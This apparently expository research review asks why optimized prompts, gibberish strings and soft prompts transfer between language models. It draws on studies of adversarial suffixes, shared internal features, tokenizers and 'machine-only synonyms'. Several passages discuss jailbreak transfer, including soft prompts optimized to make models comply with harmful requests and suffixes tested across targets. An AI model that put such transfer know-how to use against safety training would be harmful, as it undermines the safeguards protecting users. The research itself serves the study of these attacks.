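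A prompt optimized on a task may also appear to transfer because the target model can do the task nearly as well without it. Melamed and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Webson and Pavlick, who found that irrelevant text can often replace the instruction in a prompt that includes worked examples, with no drop in performance. In that setting, a gibberish instruction would appear to transfer perfectly, as would almost any other text. Any test of transfer therefore needs scores for random tokens and for no prompt for comparison.

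### Shared ancestry and training data

Vicuna's developers made it by training Llama 2 on conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online. It may therefore respond to odd text somewhat as ChatGPT does, which would make a string found on Vicuna more likely to transfer to OpenAI's models.

The GPT-4 grades for the 14 chat models give little support to this idea. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did about as well with the twins as the Llama 2 chat models, and Gemini Pro, which is not known to descend from Vicuna or its parents, did best. The grades depend heavily on how each model handles garbled requests, so ancestry could still have an effect that the grades don't reveal. But they show that transfer doesn't require a close family tie.

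All the Pythia models were trained on the same data, so the experiment doesn't show how transfer changes when the training data changes.

Better evidence comes from *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025), which studied 16 models that accept both images and text. Each combines an existing language model with an existing image encoder, and several share the same language model. The researchers optimized adversarial suffixes on two of the models at a time and tested them, without any image, on the other 14. A single suffix's success rate ranged from 0 to 100% across the targets. It tended to be higher on targets whose language models were from the same family as those of the source models, while sharing an image encoder made little or no difference.

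*An Engorgio Prompt Makes Large Language Model Babble on* also warns that transfer depends on how similar the source and target are, which weakens its own inference. Models fine-tuned from the same base model have nearly the same values for most of their weights, so a string that works on several of them may only show that fine-tuning left a quirk of the base model in place. Long output is also easy to reproduce, since a model could run on simply because the preceding text looks unfinished.

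### Shared tokenizer fragments

A token that is only a piece of a word can keep some of the meaning of the words it comes from. Melamed and colleagues describe an example. In 2022 Daras and Dimakis found that garbled text in pictures made by OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 could serve as a prompt. One such phrase, "Apoploe vesrreaitais", produced pictures of birds. Millière pointed out that it resembles *Apodidae* and *Ploceidae*, the Latin names of two bird families, and suggested that the effect may come from how the model splits words into pieces.

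If he is right, the phrase had human meaning all along, because it contained parts of scientific names that few readers would recognize. The same could be true of some odd strings in twins, and readers who know only English will tend to overestimate how much of a multilingual string is nonsense.

RoBERTa uses GPT-2's vocabulary, so both model families split a non-word such as "imentariesariesaryary" into the same tokens. The transfer of task prompts between them therefore can't show whether such a non-word would still work if it were split differently.

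Transfer doesn't require a shared tokenizer, though. Gemini Pro and the GPT models split text differently from Vicuna and still answered most of the twins. Duan and colleagues also chose their strings by how well they worked under two tokenizers. The fragments probably matter most for strings with few whole words, but nobody has measured transfer for those strings separately.

### Shared non-semantic features

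The clearest support for this explanation should come from searches that can't use meaningful words. Duan and colleagues ran one with the original tokens banned, and it did much worse than their usual search. No comparable result supports the explanation.

Direct studies of what models have in common find many shared features, most of them readable by humans. *SharedSAE* (2026) studied four language models with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a model's internal state as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Each entry is a direction in the state and serves as a feature. The study fitted one dictionary to all four models and labeled 90 of the shared entries by concept. The labels were the same across all four models for 88 entries and partly agreed for the other two entries.

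They also tested whether 12 of the shared features had the same effect in each model, by adding each feature's direction to the model's internal state as it generated text. Features for geological strata and for text in capital letters changed the output of all four models. Features for religious discourse, war reporting and nutrition changed the output of three. Features that only detect certain tokens, such as month names, did not change the output of any model.

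This suggests how a string could transfer without any hidden code. If four models share a feature for geology, a jumble containing two or three geological terms can activate it in all of them. The capital-letters feature is slightly different, since people can see capitals but they aren't part of what a text means. A labeling procedure tends to give every feature some label, and 90 features are a small sample, so unreadable shared features may exist elsewhere in the dictionary. Still, the study shows that models can share many internal features that are all meaningful to people.

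Prompts can also have effects unrelated to their subject. Batorski and colleagues concluded that their irrelevant system prompts exploit idiosyncratic interactions between one model, one benchmark and one prompt. Their results are less clear on whether the effects depend on the benchmark. On the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, a single irrelevant prompt used for all seven benchmarks averaged 73.3%, the same as separate prompts chosen for each. On the three smaller models, the single prompt averaged 1.7 to 4.2 points lower than the separate prompts.

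If the researchers are right that the prompts are specific to a model, the prompts resemble Nakkiran's images, which have a real effect on one model that doesn't transfer to others. There would then be no reason to expect a prompt to transfer just because its effect is unrelated to its meaning.

### Why strings can transfer when internal vectors do not

Gupta and colleagues wanted to explain why some attacks transfer between models and others don't. Adversarial images transfer between image classifiers, and adversarial suffixes sometimes transfer between language models, but two earlier studies found that images optimized to break the safety training of models that accept both images and text did not transfer. Gupta and colleagues propose that changes to the input can transfer because models trained on similar data compute similar functions of the input, while changes to a model's internal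 vectors generally can't because each model arranges those vectors differently.

Two models can give the same output for every input even though their hidden layers differ. For example, suppose model A copies two numbers, a and b, into a hidden layer and outputs the first hidden number. Model B copies them too, but then rotates the hidden layer by 90 degrees, which turns (a, b) into (−b, a), and outputs the second hidden number. Both models output a.

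| Situation | Hidden layer of A | Output of A | Hidden layer of B | Output of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input (3, 2) | (3, 2) | 3 | (−2, 3) | 3 |
| Input changed to (4, 2) | (4, 2) | 4 | (−2, 4) | 4 |
| Input (3, 2), with 1 added to the first hidden number | (4, 2) | 4 | (−1, 3) | 3 |

Adding 1 to the first input number raises both outputs by 1. Adding 1 to the first hidden number raises A's output by 1 and leaves B's unchanged, because B doesn't use that number for its output.

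Gupta and colleagues prove a general version. Suppose the second model's hidden layer is a random rotation of the first model's, and an attacker finds the most damaging small change to the first model's hidden layer. The damage to the second model, divided by the damage to the first, is then the cosine of a random angle. Its average is 0, and half the time the change pushes the second model's output in the opposite direction. With H hidden numbers, the typical size of the ratio is about √(2/(πH)). For a model with 4,096 hidden numbers, that is about 1.2%, and the chance of a ratio of 10% or more is below three in a billion. (The researchers describe the damage itself as falling exponentially with H. By their formula it falls with the square root of H, and only the chance of strong transfer falls exponentially.)

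They tested the idea on ten image classifiers with the same design and different random starting points. Changes to the pixels transferred well, but changes to hidden layers mostly did not, apart from occasional partial success at the first layer. For language models, they optimized soft prompts of 80 vectors to make one model comply with harmful requests. These prompts almost never worked when copied into other models with vectors of the same size.

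Soft prompts did transfer well among 13 closely related models, and this exception supports the explanation. The researchers made these models by fine-tuning one 3-billion-parameter Llama model on three datasets and saving it at several stages. For the same text, the internal states of any two of them pointed in nearly the same direction, with an average cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with below 0.05 for independently developed models.

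They also measured centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the pattern of similarities among many texts inside one model with the pattern inside another. A rotation leaves that pattern unchanged, so models A and B would have a cosine similarity of 0 and a CKA of 1. CKA was as high as 0.99 for some pairs of independently developed models and around 0.4 for others. When CKA is high, two models may hold much the same information in different coordinates, so a soft prompt's failure to transfer is not evidence that they lack shared features.

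The researchers acknowledge weaknesses in the experiments. Results of the soft-prompt attacks varied widely between random starts, even on the source model, and real models differ by more than a rotation.

The proof has a bigger gap for gibberish. It assumes that the two models compute the same function for every possible input, but training makes models agree only on text like their training data. Suppose a third model, C, outputs the first input number plus five times the second, and the second number is always 0 in ordinary text. A and C agree on all ordinary text, but changing the second number from 0 to 1 raises C's output by 5 and leaves A's the same. A search run on C would change the second number, because it has the most effect, and the resulting input would fail on A.

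A string can be given to any model, whereas a soft prompt is made of vectors that usually work only in the model they were optimized for. This explains why strings can transfer at all, but gibberish transfers only if the models also respond similarly to very unusual inputs. That is a bigger assumption for gibberish than for a garbled sentence, because gibberish is much further from ordinary text and searches select whatever affects the source model most. Similar responses would be striking if the strings were far from anything in the models' training data, but much less so if the models mostly respond to the ordinary words in them.

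### Tuned vectors and ordinary words

Models A and B differ only in their coordinates, so if B's users knew the rotation between them, they could apply it to the hidden change and get the same effect. In *Wayward Concepts in Multimodal Models*, Trabucco, Gurinas and colleagues (2025) tried this kind of translation with soft prompts for visual concepts.

They used three models that take text as input. Stable Diffusion 2.1 generates images, OWL-v2 finds objects in images, and the third model is a classifier based on CLIP, which matches images with text. For each model and each of 40 concepts, they optimized a new word vector until the model could generate, find or classify the concept. They did this from ten starting words and with four limits on how far the vector could move, which gave 4,800 vectors.

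To move a vector between models, they fitted a linear map T on the more than 40,000 words that the models share. If x(w) is the vector for word w in the target model and y(w) its vector in the source model, T minimizes the average of

‖ x(w) − T y(w) ‖²

The optimized vectors lost much of their performance after the move. Vectors of ordinary words, held out when the map was fitted, went through the same kind of map and worked nearly as well as the target model's own. Randomly chosen vectors close to ordinary words gave a similar result. Most studies of soft prompts leave out this control. It shows that the map can carry meaning from one model to another, so the optimized vectors must depend on something it doesn't carry.

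An optimized vector could stay closer to its starting word than to any other word and still make the model produce an unrelated object. For example, one whose nearest word was "cat" made Stable Diffusion draw a vase. Starting from a related word gave no clear advantage over starting from an unrelated one. Trabucco and colleagues conclude that these vectors behave more like adversarial examples than like words.

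The three models also perform different tasks, so even with a perfect map, a vector tuned for drawing a dog might not contain the information a detector needs, though ordinary word vectors work despite this difference.

The finding is mildly encouraging for gibberish prompts. A hard prompt can use only the vectors of real tokens, where these models line up best. It can't use the spaces between them, where model-specific solutions are easy to find. This may partly explain why hard prompts transfer better than soft prompts. The finding doesn't cover unusual combinations of real tokens, which still give a search plenty of room to find model-specific quirks.

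### A possible machine-only synonym

The most direct candidate for a shared response without human meaning is the response to a single English word. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues taught new words to Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open model from Google. The method adds one new token to a frozen model and trains only that token's vector. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) had introduced it as a proof of concept. To teach a word for brevity, they put "Give me a … answer" after ordinary questions, with the new token in the gap, and trained its vector on one-sentence replies.

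They then asked Gemma for synonyms of the new word, and its suggestions included "lack". Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut the average reply from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. On Gemini-2.5-Flash, a much larger Google model, the median reply fell from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call "lack" a machine-only synonym, a word that seems unrelated to a concept but makes models behave as if it meant that concept. The trained vector itself could not have moved to Gemini, so the effect transferred through a word that Gemma associated with it.

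This is better evidence than a gibberish twin in one respect, because there is only one word to explain. It is a whole word that any tokenizer can handle, so hidden fragments aren't an issue. The researchers also checked that it shares no word pieces with the synonyms for brevity they could think of, such as "laconic".

It is less clear that people cannot understand the meaning. "Lack" means that something is missing, so a person asked for "a lack answer" might well write a bare one, though nobody tested this with people. In one reply, Gemma's recipe for tiramisu was similarly bare: "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat."

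Missing controls also limit what the transfer result shows. The researchers compared "a lack answer" with no added request, so they can't rule out that many odd words in that position would shorten Gemini's replies. "Record" had no effect on Gemma, so not every word works on that model. Google makes both models, so shared ancestry could also explain the transfer. Hewitt and colleagues mention a 2025 study by Cloud and colleagues, which found that sequences with no apparent meaning can pass on concepts between models of the same family.

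The wider set of synonyms is less mysterious than the example. Hewitt and colleagues trained new words for seven concepts and measured how far each suggested synonym moved Gemma from its normal behavior toward the training examples. The trained words closed 92% of that gap on average, the best single synonyms 39%, and the synonyms that Gemma gave most often 25%. Two synonyms that would not surprise a person are "lengthy" for longer replies, which closed 13%, and "precise" for shorter ones, which closed 48%.

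Some of the synonyms Gemma gives look unrelated to the trained behavior, probably because each new vector started as a copy of the vector for an existing word, either "accurate" or "single". The synonyms for the word that meant short replies were "exact", "precise", "accurate" and "identical". For a word that made the model use "like" more often, they were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". Each list consists of the starting word and its synonyms, and the second list closed at most 5% of the gap.

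"Lack" doesn't fit that pattern. It isn't a synonym of "accurate", and it had a large effect on Gemma. To show that two models share a meaning for "lack" that people don't have, researchers would need to try many unrelated words in the same request, run them on models from other companies, and ask people the same questions.
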